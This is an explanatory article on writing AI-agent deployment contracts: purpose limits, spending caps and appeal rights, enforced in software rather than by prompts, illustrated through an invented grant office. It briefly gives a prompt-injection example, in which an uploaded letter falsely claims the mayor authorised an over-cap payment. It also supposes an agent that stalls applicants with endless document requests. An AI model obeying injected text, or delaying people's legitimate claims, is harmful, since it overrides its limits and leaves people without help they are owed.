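# Engagement contracts for AI deployments: writing purpose limits, caps and appeal in machine-enforceable form

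## What an engagement contract contains

An engagement contract states what one deployment of an AI system is for, how much it may do or spend, and how people can challenge its decisions. Unlike an ordinary services agreement, it puts some or all of its terms in a form that software can apply. Such terms matter most for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as payments, messages or database queries. Someone can still throw away a bad letter drafted by a chatbot, but once an agent has sent 5,000 euros to the wrong account, a contract on paper can only help to recover the money.

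The literature has no settled definition of "engagement contract", and related terms are also unsettled. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, define an "Agent Contract" as a tuple of seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ): the inputs the agent accepts, the outputs it owes, the skills it may use, a resource budget, a time limit, success criteria, and conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, defines a "behavior contract" as a versioned specification of what an agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must hold back for lack of evidence. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) uses "contract" to mean a formal description of the states a system may be in, with any other state counting as a breach, plus a list of the tools an agent may call. Holmström (2026) uses the term "delegation contracts" and wants organisations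 to renegotiate the authority they delegate as models and tools change.

Ye and Tan worry about runaway bills, while Song worries about agents whose behaviour changes when a supplier retires a model version. An engagement contract addresses many of the same concerns, but it also covers people outside the organisation, who need a way to object.

### The parties and their terms

The provider is the company that supplies the model or agent. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. The affected person is someone whom the system's decisions concern and who has usually not signed any agreement.

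According to the legal news site Above the Law, the provider typically controls the model, its training data, its guardrails and the timing of updates, while the deployer decides which systems the agent connects to and what instructions it receives. The person affected by the agent's actions controls none of these. Provider and deployer often both contribute to an unexpected result, so a clause that binds only one of them can fail to address the cause.

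Consider an invented case. A city housing office, the deployer, hires an agent from a software company to process 1,000 applications a month for hardship grants. The applicants are the affected persons. The terms, invented like the office, are these:

| Kind of clause | Terms for the grant office |
|---|---|
| Purpose limit | The agent may check documents, request missing papers and approve grants. An official decides every refusal. Nobody may use the applicants' data for fraud scoring or immigration enforcement. |
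| Caps | The agent may approve up to 500 euros per grant, and up to 60,000 euros a month in all. |
| Appeal | An applicant has 30 days to appeal. The office has 10 working days to answer. |

A purpose limit states what people may use the system or its data for. In the grant office's version, the list of permitted tasks is fairly easy to police, but the ban on other uses is harder, because a bank statement that proves hardship also shows every cash deposit, and a fraud unit in the same building could learn a lot from it. *Machine-readable governance*, a 2026 post from the ODI, a non-profit that works on trust in data, calls it "purpose drift" when people collect data for one use, then combine or rework it for another. The law firm Lander & Rogers advises customers to word an agent's purpose narrowly enough to permit no unintended activity, and to contractually require the vendor to keep testing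 whether the agent stays within it.

A cap is a numerical limit on money, computation, time, volume or number of actions. The grant office's two caps interact. At 500 euros each, 60,000 euros pays for 120 grants, against 1,000 applications. Unless most applicants ask for small sums or fail the criteria, the money will run out before the end of the month, so the contract needs a rule for the next application in the queue. The agent cannot approve that application, and only an official can refuse it.

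A right of appeal lets an affected person contest a decision and have someone look at it again. The applicant starts an appeal after hearing the decision, so the official who decides each refusal beforehand does not provide one. An applicant may also appeal an approval, for example after asking for 450 euros and getting 200.

The technical frameworks have no appeal clause. Under Song's behavior contract, the agent escalates some decisions to an accountable person, but the agent's own rules determine when, and the applicant cannot request it. In Ye and Tan's scheme, a contract moves from "drafted" to "active" and then to one of four end states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. If the success criteria don't catch a mistake, a wrongly decided application can end as "fulfilled", and the contract cannot leave that state.

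### One clause in four forms

Putting limits on an agent can mean writing a prose contract, publishing a declared term (a machine-readable term that nothing forces the reader to obey), enforcing a rule in software, or adding an instruction to the model's prompt. The table below shows the 500-euro cap in each form. The right-hand column assumes that the form is used alone and that the agent tries to approve 620 euros.

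| Form | The cap in that form | What happens to the 620 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Prose contract | "The Agent shall not approve any grant exceeding EUR 500." | The payment goes out. The office may have a claim against the provider afterwards. |
| Declared term | `{"action": "approve_grant", "max_eur": 500}` in a public file | The payment goes out, unless the agent's developer built it to read and apply the file. |
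| Enforced rule | `if action == "approve_grant" and amount_eur > 500: refer("official")` | The payment waits for an official. |
| Prompt instruction | "Approve grants of up to 500 euros. Pass larger ones to an official." | The payment goes out. The model has already departed from the instruction. |

Declared terms have the longest record on the web. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Greenwood and Stern propose that platforms publish their terms of service in a structured format for agents, and compare it to robots.txt, the file that sets out a website's rules for crawlers. An agent can ignore a terms file, just as a crawler can ignore robots.txt, so they add a checkpoint where the agent compares its plan with the terms before a transaction, flags any conflict and, if necessary, asks a person. The checkpoint is part of the agent's own workflow, so whoever builds the agent decides whether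 to include it.

An enforced rule needs a policy engine and an enforcement point. A policy engine is software that takes a proposed action and a set of rules and returns allow, deny or refer to a person. An enforcement point is a place where the system can still stop the action, in this case somewhere between the agent and the city's payment system. Suppose an applicant uploads a letter claiming that the mayor has authorised the full 620 euros. The letter may convince the model, but it doesn't change the policy engine's result, because the rule tests only the amount. The same test also allows two grants of 310 euros to one household. Any judge would recognise that split as a way around the limit, but a drafter can't foresee every such case.

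A prompt instruction is weaker because the model processes it as text, alongside the applicant's letter and everything else. Ye and Tan cite research on TALE, a method that has models reason within a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. TALE cut token use by 68 percent and reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent. Yet the models often overran the budget when it was tight, and Ye and Tan conclude that prompting alone cannot enforce a strict limit. The finding concerns tokens rather than euros, but an instruction that works on average and often fails when the limit is tight is still a poor way to write a cap. Song adds that long prompts are hard to maintain because their parts affect one another, so an edit that fixes one case routinely breaks another. Song therefore places prohibitions outside the model.

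Most serious deployments will need several of the forms at once, and the versions can stop matching. For example, the office might raise the limit to 600 euros in the signed contract while nobody updates the machine-enforceable rule. Song proposes keeping one versioned specification in which every rule has a permanent identifier, such as R03. Tests, runtime policies and logs cite the identifier, but the specification never cites them, so engineers can rename a tool without reopening the contract. An automated check can also report any rule that lacks a test. Song illustrates the method with two case studies but acknowledges that neither is a controlled experiment, so whether it reduces errors in practice remains open.

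### Where the idea comes from

Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". His example was a car bought on credit, where the software returns control of the car keys to the bank if the borrower stops paying. He also called for hardship exceptions and warned against disabling the car while it was doing 75 on the freeway. Szabo (1996) described the vending machine as the primitive ancestor of smart contracts, since it takes coins, dispenses the product, and holds less cash than a break-in would cost. He also distinguished proactive security, which makes a breach expensive beforehand, from reactive security, such as courts and audits. The enforced rule in the grant office is a form of proactive security, while the prose clause is reactive.

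Szabo's design goal of privity, under which third parties other than designated arbitrators and intermediaries have no say in enforcing a contract, fits a public office badly. Szabo (1995), in *Smart Contracts Glossary*, counts as a third party anyone who has not agreed to the contract, which describes every grant applicant. Privity keeps strangers out of a private bargain such as a car loan, but in the grant office it would shut out the people the system exists to serve, so an appeal clause must deliberately give them a say. Szabo also warned of a related danger he called "smart fine print", in which software acts in ways that a party to the transaction cannot see, as when a supermarket till links customers' names to their purchases without telling them. That is a good reason to publish a declared term even where an enforced rule already has the same effect.

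Unlike Szabo, who began with the machine, Ian Grigg began with the document. In 1995 he was looking for a way to issue tradable bonds over the internet. *The Ricardian Contract* describes a single signed text, readable by people and programs, in which an issuer sets out what a bond or a unit of currency entitles its holder to. Software computes a hash from the text, a short number that changes if the wording changes, and writes it into every payment record. The issuer cannot quietly rewrite the terms later, because the old records still contain the old text's hash. After about 20 financial instruments, Grigg reported that programs needed only a few fields, such as decimal places and currency labels, and that there had been no demand to parse every field. The grant office's contract divides in much the same way, with 500, 60,000, 30 and 10 as fields and what counts as hardship left in prose.

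Grigg (2015), in *On the intersection of Ricardian and Smart Contracts*, later compared the two inventions using the example of a crowdfunding scheme. Code can collect the contributions and return them if the total falls short, but it doesn't record what the project is or what contributors can do if it fails. Grigg wanted to combine the two because the Ricardian contract records meaning and the smart contract performs actions. He added that in law neither is precisely the contract, which is the agreement between the parties.

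The enforcement side of an engagement contract comes more from software operations than from finance. In a practice called policy as code, teams that run large computer systems keep rules such as "no database may accept connections from the open internet" in files, and a program tests each proposed change against them. The ODI uses the term more broadly to cover both regulatory and operational constraints that data infrastructure can evaluate. In September 2026, the ODI was still investigating, through its project on AI agents, whether existing vocabularies and policy frameworks can express a purpose limit and whether systems can enforce one when an agent queries data.

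Lawyers have been moving towards similar limits in written contracts. The law firm Mayer Brown argues in *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) that the provider of an agent acting for a customer resembles an outsourcing firm more than a seller of software. It borrows from outsourcing contracts a "delegation of authority", which lists what the provider may do through its agents (offer an on-site service call, say) and what it may not (offer refunds). "Policy guardrails" add the thresholds at which the agent must stop and ask a person. The firm's advice to sellers, *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026), recommends the same kind of list as an "Agent Scope" or "Automation Authority" schedule, covering permitted actions, accessible systems, triggers and points of human approval. For companies that install agents in a client's business, *Key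 contract issues in agentic AI implementation and integration deals* (2026) recommends that the scope of work start from the business process and specify which decisions the agent may make and where human review remains.

With such a schedule, the customer knows what it is buying, and the provider is less likely to be held responsible for actions it never meant to offer. Mayer Brown also expects providers to be more willing to warrant an agent's compliance when the schedule is precise. For the grant office, the schedule would contain nearly all the purpose limits and caps, in prose that an engineer could translate more or less line by line. It would not include the appeal. Mayer Brown recommends that providers log every decision their agents make in a legible form, but it gives the right to audit those logs to the customer. An applicant who wants to know why the agent asked three times for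 the same payslip would therefore have to go through the housing office.

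## Deciding which clauses a machine can apply

An engineer can turn the grant office's 500-euro cap into one line of code. The duty to answer an appeal within 10 working days also contains a number, but no line of code will make an official write the answer. Drafters therefore need to sort the clauses before they pick a format or a policy engine. Four questions do most of the sorting:

1. Which facts does the clause turn on?
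2. Which machine observes those facts?
3. Does it observe them before the act takes effect?
4. Would two careful readers, given the same facts, reach the same answer?

Software can prevent a breach of a clause if it has the facts in time and readers agree on how to apply the clause. If the facts arrive too late, software can still detect a breach, but a person has to remedy it. If readers disagree, the clause needs human judgement, however good the data are.

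The last question has a counterpart in legal scholarship. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, summarise Surden's "variable determinacy thesis", which holds that law suits computation where officials have so little leeway that their decisions are predictable. Personal income tax is their example. The grant office's eight clauses come out like this:

| Clause | Facts it turns on | What observes them, and when | Would two readers agree? | Treatment |
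|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent only checks documents, requests papers and approves grants | Which tool the agent calls | The gateway to the tools, before the call | Yes | Enforce beforehand |
| 2. An official decides every refusal | Who entered the refusal | The case system, before the letter goes out | Yes | Enforce beforehand |
| 3. At most 500 euros per grant | The amount | The payment gateway, before payment | Yes, once "grant" has a definition | Enforce beforehand |
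| 4. At most 60,000 euros a month | The amount and the running total | The payment gateway, before payment | Yes, once "month" has a definition | Enforce beforehand |
| 5. No fraud scoring or immigration enforcement with applicants' data | What people do with the data after reading them | Access logs, usually after the data have left | Mostly | Detect afterwards |
| 6. An applicant has 30 days to appeal | The dates of the decision and the appeal | The appeals portal, before it accepts or rejects the appeal | Yes, once the starting day is fixed | Enforce beforehand |
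| 7. The office answers within 10 working days | The dates of the appeal and the answer | The case system, once the time has run out | Yes | Detect afterwards |
| 8. Grants go to people in hardship | Income, rent, debts, illness, family | Documents show part of it | No | Leave to human judgement |

The third column depends on how the office builds the system. If the agent paid with a bank card instead of through the payment gateway, the office would learn about a 620-euro payment only from the statement.

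Software can't fully check the clauses in two of the rows. It can confirm that an official's account entered a refusal, but not that the official read the file first. The agent also decides what counts as "hardship" whenever it approves a grant, and no rule checks its judgement. The contract can do little more than cap the amount lost to a mistaken approval and let officials re-decide a sample of approvals.

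A clause can pass all four questions and still be unsuited to strict enforcement. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues point out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that lawmakers often assume some leniency from the people who will apply a law. They propose that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human discretion in another. The grant office's portal can automatically accept every appeal that arrives within 30 days. An appeal on day 31 from someone who spent the month in hospital should go to an official, because a clerk at a counter might well have accepted it.

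### Prohibitions and deadlines

Computer scientists have a precise account of what software can enforce by watching a program run. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) traces it to Schneider, who in 2000 considered a monitor that observes a program, has no information about its future behaviour, and can intervene only by aborting it. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are, informally, rules of the form "this never happens". More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could satisfy the rule.

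Suppose the grant agent checks the documents, pays 620 euros and sends a letter. The payment breaks the cap, and no later event can undo the breach. The monitor can therefore enforce the cap by blocking the payment when the agent attempts it. It cannot enforce a rule such as "every appeal eventually gets an answer" this way, because no single moment breaks the rule. Even after 500 days of silence an answer could still arrive, and aborting the program would ensure that it never did. Theorists call this kind of rule a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens.

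The office's actual clause sets a deadline, so a breach can be detected. If the tenth working day ends without an answer, nothing afterwards can repair the breach, so the clause is also a safety property by the definition above, provided the run includes the passing of days. Halting the run still can't enforce the clause, because the breach occurs when the day ends, and no monitor can prevent that. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* describes a later extension of Schneider's model that separates controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, from actions it can only observe. A payment is controllable but the end of a working day is only observable, so "never pay more than 500 euros" and "answer within 10 working days" need different treatment, even though checking either one only requires comparing two numbers.

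Ligatti, Bauer and Walker asked what monitors could enforce with more than an off switch. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) lists the four types in their hierarchy. The examples here come from the grant office:

| Monitor | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | End the run | Shut the agent down when it tries to pay 620 euros |
| Suppression automaton | Drop an action and let the run continue | Discard the 620-euro payment while the agent moves on to the next application |
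| Insertion automaton | Add an action | Send the head of the office a reminder on day 8 |
| Edit automaton | Drop and add actions | Hold a payment until the letter about appeals has gone out, then release it |

Edit automata can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) explains that a property is enforceable in this sense if an edit automaton can turn invalid runs into valid ones by suppressing and inserting actions. Whether software can enforce the 10-day clause therefore depends on what it could insert. A reminder wouldn't answer the appeal. Software could allow the appeal by default on the tenth day, but that might approve a 620-euro grant that no official has looked at. Rejecting the appeal by default would arguably breach the clause that reserves refusals for officials. Unless the parties agree on one of these defaults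 and adjust the other clauses to fit, software can only remind people and record the breach.

Engineers can still run both kinds of clause in one monitor. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a design for policies that run inside the core of an operating system. The design runs small automata in parallel, one for each safety clause and one for each "bounded-response" clause (if one thing happens, another must follow within a set limit). Each event first updates a shared memory, so every automaton works from the same facts. Each bounded-response automaton also keeps its own record, which starts empty. In the grant office, that record would hold the appeals still waiting for an answer.

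Prohibitions have another weakness, since an agent can obey all of them by doing nothing. Of the eight clauses, only the seventh sets the office a deadline, and it covers appeals, so the first decision has none. An agent could keep asking for one more payslip without overpaying, refusing anyone or breaking a rule, while the applicant waits for rent money. The drafter should add a deadline for the first decision, even though software can only report when it is missed.

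### Gaps and vague words

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and writing it all down would cost too much. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compare the objective that designers give an AI system to such a contract. When the parties are people, law and culture fill many of the gaps with implied terms. For example, a cleaner whose contract mentions only floors still knows not to throw out photographs lying on them.

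A policy engine has no knowledge of human custom to draw on, so if the drafter overlooked a case, it applies the rule as written or returns an error. A language model may well guess what whoever wrote a hardship scheme would have wanted, because its training text contains a great deal of human custom. But the office can't inspect that guess beforehand the way it can inspect a rule. The simplest fix is a default that sends any case no rule covers to an official.

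Drafters often choose vague words on purpose. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) gives "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" as examples of what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. Such words leave room for context and changing social norms. Replacing one with a number makes the clause executable but can change who benefits.

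Escher and colleagues observed this with "undue hardship", a close relative of the grant office's term. They gave 15 teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and up to five hours to build a web tool that would tell debtors how it applied to them. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The excerpt covers debts that survive bankruptcy, including student loans unless repaying them would impose "undue hardship". Most US courts ask whether the debtor could maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, whether the debtor's situation is likely to last, and whether the debtor has tried in good faith to repay. Other courts weigh all the circumstances.

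None of the nine computer science teams recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six asked users whether they faced it, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out, so its tool treated every student loan as ineligible for forgiveness. The law students all saw the ambiguity. Five of the six mixed teams resolved it by making the courts' tests stricter, and the sixth referred users to a lawyer. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have forgiven the loans of people above it.

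The law students knew the standard was flexible but tightened it anyway, because they thought code needed a clear boundary. The grant office would be tempted to do the same. An income threshold is easy to test, but it would turn away a family just above it whose boiler broke in January.

### Clear rules also go wrong

The bankruptcy excerpt also had a part that lawyers don't dispute, which covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans. A tool has to handle each kind separately, and only 2 of the 15 did so correctly, one from a computer science team and one from a mixed team. Some showed no more questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had student loans never learned about relief for them. Several teams believed that people could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in a course.

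The participants were students and recent graduates working for a few hours, conditions that Escher and colleagues compare to those of nonprofits and legal hackathons. Their result of two out of 15 therefore doesn't estimate the success rate of a commercial vendor with testers and years of releases. The participants' failure to notice their mistakes is more worrying. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists, but none of the six law students, were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases.

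Even a speed limit, which only requires comparing two numbers, can be coded in very different ways. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested this in a paper that Robohub (2013) lists as *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* According to *Strict-ish liability?* on the Practical Ethics blog, 52 programmers each wrote software to issue mock tickets from one car's speed record over an hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The law forbids speeding but doesn't specify whether ten minutes of it is one offence or hundreds, because police officers with speed guns never had to decide.

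According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), one group of students had to implement "the letter of the law", while another received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. Students in the first group found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would, since most officers tolerate speeds 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. One reason for tolerance is that the car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

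The grant office also has a counting problem. If the agent requests 620 euros, is blocked and tries twice more, the log may show one breach or three. The difference matters if the provider pays a penalty per breach, so the contract should define what counts as a single breach.

### When a language model does the translating

The programmers in these experiments wrote their rules by hand, but an office drafting rules now would probably ask a language model for a first version. Wiles tried this with GPT-4 in January 2024. He asked it to translate four English statements into a logic in which each norm pairs input conditions with an obligation, permission or definition as output. He accepted all four translations at the time, but discovered while preparing the 2026 paper that three were wrong.

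The first statement required anyone who was blond or not wearing a tie to leave the room. GPT-4's function returned "true" for everybody. Three of its four test cases expected "true", so the results looked right. The error showed only in the case of Alice, who wore a tie and wasn't blond, but whom the function still required to leave. Another statement obliged a secretary to write down whatever a manager had to do, but the code never checked whether the person was a manager. The output of one test contradicted the correct expectation GPT-4 had written in a comment beside it, but Wiles didn't notice and GPT-4 didn't flag it. The third error concerned a satellite that had to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would count as zero metres away.

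The remaining translation, "every man is obliged to run", worked but put the classification inside the rule. Wiles would keep definitions separate from obligations, so that changing what a word covers doesn't require editing every rule that uses it. The grant office should do the same with "household", which could appear in several rules.

Wiles calls his test exploratory. It used one model in one long session, and he judged the results himself. The model is also nearly three years old, and he expects newer ones to translate better, so three in four is not a reliable estimate of today's error rate. The test is more useful for showing how errors escape notice. The code ran and read plausibly, so its author had no reason to check it again. A better model would make fewer such errors, but a tired reviewer would also have less reason to look for them.

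### Checking a translation

Undetected errors of this kind can be expensive. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) describes Australia's "robodebt" system, in which encoded legal errors led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts. The resulting class action settlement was worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. The grant office is far smaller, but it also makes decisions about people who have little money to spare while they wait for someone to find an error.

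One safeguard is to have two people encode each clause without consulting each other. Witt and colleagues tried a version of this with three legally trained research assistants and the Australian Copyright Act. In the first week, the assistants independently encoded four exceptions to copyright. At the start of the second, they spent two hours agreeing on basic terms, then independently encoded other sections. The researchers measured how much of the code each pair shared, before and after tidying up differences in spelling and structure:

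| Average overlap between coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Agreeing on vocabulary seems to help a great deal with terms and much less with rules. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from three people who coded different sections each week. The measure also compares wording rather than meaning, so it can record a difference when one coder writes "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another writes it as two rules with the same effect.

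For a contract, it makes more sense to compare results. The grant office can run both versions on last month's files and look at every case where they differ. Some differences will be bugs. Others will show that two careful people understood the clause differently, so the office can measure the answer to the fourth sorting question instead of guessing. If differences in interpretation persist after the drafter has clarified the wording, an official should apply the clause. Double encoding won't catch a mistake that both coders make, though, and two runs of the same language model are especially likely to share one.

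Past files also contain few awkward cases, so someone has to invent them. For the grant office, a useful set would include:

- requests for 500.00 and 500.01 euros;
- a request for 400 euros when the month's total stands at 59,700;
- a grant that the agent approves on 31 March and the city pays on 1 April;
- an appeal that arrives 30 days after the applicant received the decision but 33 days after the office posted it.

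Each condition in a rule also needs two test cases that differ only in that condition and should produce different results. If every test of the 500-euro rule used an amount above 500 euros, a rule that referred all grants to an official would pass.

The person who wrote the clause should then review the results. In half of Escher and colleagues' mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. One told the computer scientist, "it doesn't seem like you need my help for that." Law students explained what they wanted in outlines and flowcharts, but these often left out what should happen to someone with several kinds of debt, so their partners guessed. In the one mixed team that got the structure right, the law student asked how the code worked and eventually wrote the instructions as if-then branches, while the computer scientist asked about the court cases.

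Few offices can count on that much mutual interest. A more modest arrangement is to show the clause's author a page of worked cases and ask which outcomes are wrong. An official who can't read code can still see that an appeal on day 30 shouldn't be rejected. Witt and colleagues would also compare the code with the meaning that courts give the text, because code can satisfy every technical convention and still misstate the law. Even restructuring a rule to suit the programming language can change its meaning.

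### One text as both contract and program

All this checking would be unnecessary if the contract were itself the program. Wiles illustrates this with an invented robot guard dog called Fluffy, whose buyer signs a contract that also serves as the dog's operating rules. The English version requires Fluffy to stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of home at night, or the manufacturer gets a poor rating. Fluffy must stay within 200 metres of home and may use its taser. Wiles writes this as three rules in Wolfram Language, a programming language with built-in data about the world, and runs five scenarios. He argues that developers no longer have to approximate the contract, because they and the lawyers share one text.

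But the three rules don't quite match the three sentences. The poor rating, the contract's only penalty, doesn't appear in the code. The English sentence permits the taser unconditionally, while the code permits it only under a condition that the contract never defines. In the scenarios, Wiles sets that condition to true or false by hand. "Night" is a label that someone supplies, so the code doesn't determine what happens at dusk.

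The five scenarios also leave one condition untested. Wiles reports that the duty to stop an intruder applies only at night and within 100 metres. But his one daytime intruder stands 150 metres away, where the duty wouldn't apply at any hour. If someone deleted the night condition from the code, all five scenarios would still produce the same results, even though Fluffy would then have a duty to stop daytime visitors within 100 metres. A scenario with a daytime visitor at 80 metres would catch the error, and it would differ from the first scenario in only one fact.

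Wiles himself found a different fault in his original tests, which reported failures although the rules had worked correctly. He also acknowledges that the system can't resolve conflicts between obligations and that "stop a person" could mean warning, blocking or tackling. The rules also don't control what the dog does. When Fluffy is 250 metres from home, the second rule only reports a violation, although the same clause could be used to keep the dog within the limit.

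Tax law offers a more promising model. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code, whose programs are meant to follow the statute clause by clause. The statute and the program remain separate texts, but a lawyer can compare them side by side. According to Wiles, tax software succeeds because its inputs and outputs are mostly numbers, its reasoning is mostly arithmetic, and every piece of evidence links back to a document.

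The grant office's caps fit that description, and its list of permitted tools comes close. Engineers could write those rules clause by clause, numbered as in the signed contract. "Hardship" would stay in prose, and an official who refuses an applicant would have to explain in prose why the word doesn't apply to the applicant's case.

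## Choosing a format in which to publish the terms

Once the grant office has sorted its clauses, its engineers can write the enforceable ones in any notation, because only the office's own policy engine has to read that notation. But other people need the terms too. A debt adviser may want to know whether the agent can approve 620 euros, and an auditor may want to know whether it could do so last March. If every city's housing office published its terms in the same format, the adviser would know where to look and could compare caps between cities. Each text would also carry a version number and dates, so an applicant could show which rules applied on the day of a decision.

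A format can't make anyone follow the terms. The web has had machine-readable terms for more than thirty years, and many of those who read them ignored them when complying cost money. Some publishers also posted terms they didn't mean.

### P3P and the browser that accepted anything

In 2002, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, made the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) a recommendation. A website described its privacy practices in a structured file, which the visitor's browser compared with the visitor's preferences. According to the trade publication Digiday, the designers first wanted browsers and sites to negotiate automatically over personal data, but settled for a policy that machines could read.

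Browsers mostly relied on a shorter version, the compact policy, which a site sent along with its cookies:

```
P3P: CP="NOI DSP COR"
```

NOI means the site collects no data identifying the visitor, DSP means it has a way to handle disputes, and COR means it will correct its mistakes. By default, Internet Explorer 6 blocked many cookies from advertisers and other third parties unless they came with an acceptable compact policy. This gave sites a strong reason to send such a policy but little reason to make it accurate.

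Cranor (2002), a privacy researcher who had helped design P3P, objected on a W3C mailing list to a workaround already under discussion. A site would send tokens that satisfied the browser's filter, plus an extra token that the browser ignored and that amounted, in her words, to "just kidding". She argued that unknown tokens don't change a policy's meaning under the specification, so the site would still be making a statement about its practices. She added that many people expected the US Federal Trade Commission to view the trick as deceptive.

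The warning had little effect. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) found errors in 11,176 of the compact policies it collected from 33,139 websites, about a third. According to IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010), many of the errors let through cookies that Internet Explorer would otherwise have blocked. Google's compact policy once began "This is not a P3P policy!", and the browser accepted that too. The researchers concluded that such practices were "rendering privacy protection tools ineffective", as quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Carnegie Mellon Study Claims Thousands of Web Sites Misrepresent Privacy Settings*.

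The researchers' software could detect only tokens that were misspelt or contradicted one another, so it counted a site without these errors as correct even if the site sold its visitors' data. Leon and colleagues point out that confirming a policy's accuracy requires first-hand knowledge of what the site does.

P3P also had too little browser support. Only Internet Explorer and, to a small extent, Mozilla used it, so most sites gained nothing by publishing a full policy. But the loophole came from a design choice that the grant office could easily repeat. Internet Explorer checked for unacceptable tokens and accepted all others, including ones it didn't recognise. Software should instead refer the case to a person when it finds a term it doesn't recognise.

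### ODRL and a shared list of purposes

P3P covered only privacy. The Open Digital Rights Language, or ODRL, a W3C recommendation since 2018, can express terms about almost any digital asset. It has three kinds of rule: a permission, a prohibition and a duty. Each can carry constraints, which compare a fact such as a date, a place or a purpose with a fixed value. Here is the grant office's ban on other uses of applicants' data, slightly shortened:

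```json
{
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "uid": "office:clause-5",
  "assigner": "office:housing-office",
  "assignee": "office:agent-provider",
  "prohibition": [{
    "target": "office:applicant-files",
    "action": "use",
    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "purpose",
      "operator": "isAnyOf",
      "rightOperand": ["office:FraudScoring",
                       "office:ImmigrationEnforcement"]
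    }]
  }]
}
```

The assigner sets the rule, and the assignee must follow it. This agreement binds only the provider, so the office would need a second agreement to bind the fraud unit in its own building. The drafter can also attach a remedy, which is a duty (such as deleting any fraud scores) that applies if someone breaks the prohibition.

By default, ODRL treats a whole policy as void if a permission conflicts with a prohibition, so the drafter should specify that prohibitions prevail. ODRL's standard way to limit elapsed time uses calendar durations, so it can't express "10 working days". Its common vocabulary grew out of publishing and has actions such as "print" and "play". An office that wants "approve a grant" has to define it in a profile, which is an extension with its own terms. If two cities write separate profiles, they share a grammar but can't compare their caps automatically.

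The Data Privacy Vocabulary fills part of this gap. A W3C community group maintains it, but it is not a W3C standard. It lists many purposes for using personal data, arranged from general to specific, including marketing, service provision, and fraud prevention and detection. If the office and its provider both use the list, they at least start from the same definitions.

The nearest entry may still be too broad. The grant agent checks applicants' documents, and noticing a forged payslip is a kind of fraud detection, so banning the vocabulary's whole fraud category would ban part of the agent's job. The fragment therefore uses the office's own term, "FraudScoring", which the office could define as a narrower purpose under that category. Software that compares only labels will miss this relationship, so whoever reads the terms also has to load the hierarchy.

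ODRL doesn't specify how a system determines the actual purpose of a request. If the fraud unit requests a file and enters "grant assessment" as its purpose, the request doesn't match the constraint and the prohibition doesn't apply.

### Responsible AI licences

ODRL terms stay with whoever holds the file that contains them, while responsible AI licences attach terms to the model itself and require anyone who shares it to pass them on. These licences became common in 2022, when the developers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion used them to release their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone could download and modify the weights, but the licences forbade certain uses. Stable Diffusion's licence requires anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to include the same restrictions in their own agreement with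 the recipient.

Some of these restrictions resemble the grant office's. Stable Diffusion's list forbids using the model to make fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, or to produce information for use in law enforcement or in immigration and asylum processes. If a provider built the grant agent on a model with such a licence, the office would inherit a rule against automatic refusals even if it had not written one itself. It should therefore check the licences of any open models the agent uses for restrictions stricter than its own.

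A program can read very little of this. Model repositories such as Hugging Face publish the licence's name as a tag, so software can reject every model with a given licence, but the restrictions are ordinary legal prose. The weights have no means of detecting a breach, so a copy on a private server works equally well for permitted and forbidden uses, and the developer may never learn of either. Contract and copyright law determine what a court would do about a breach.

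### Policy Cards

A licence covers everyone who uses a model, whereas the grant office needs terms for one deployment. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposed a format for this level in October 2025. A Policy Card is a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, with ten required sections. The right-hand column shows how the grant office might fill them in:

| Section | What it holds | Grant office |
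|---|---|---|
| `meta` | Name, version, owner, dates | The current version and who is responsible for it |
| `scope` | Application, people concerned, jurisdiction | Hardship grants in one city |
| `applicable_policies` | Laws and internal rules behind the card | The grant scheme and data protection law |
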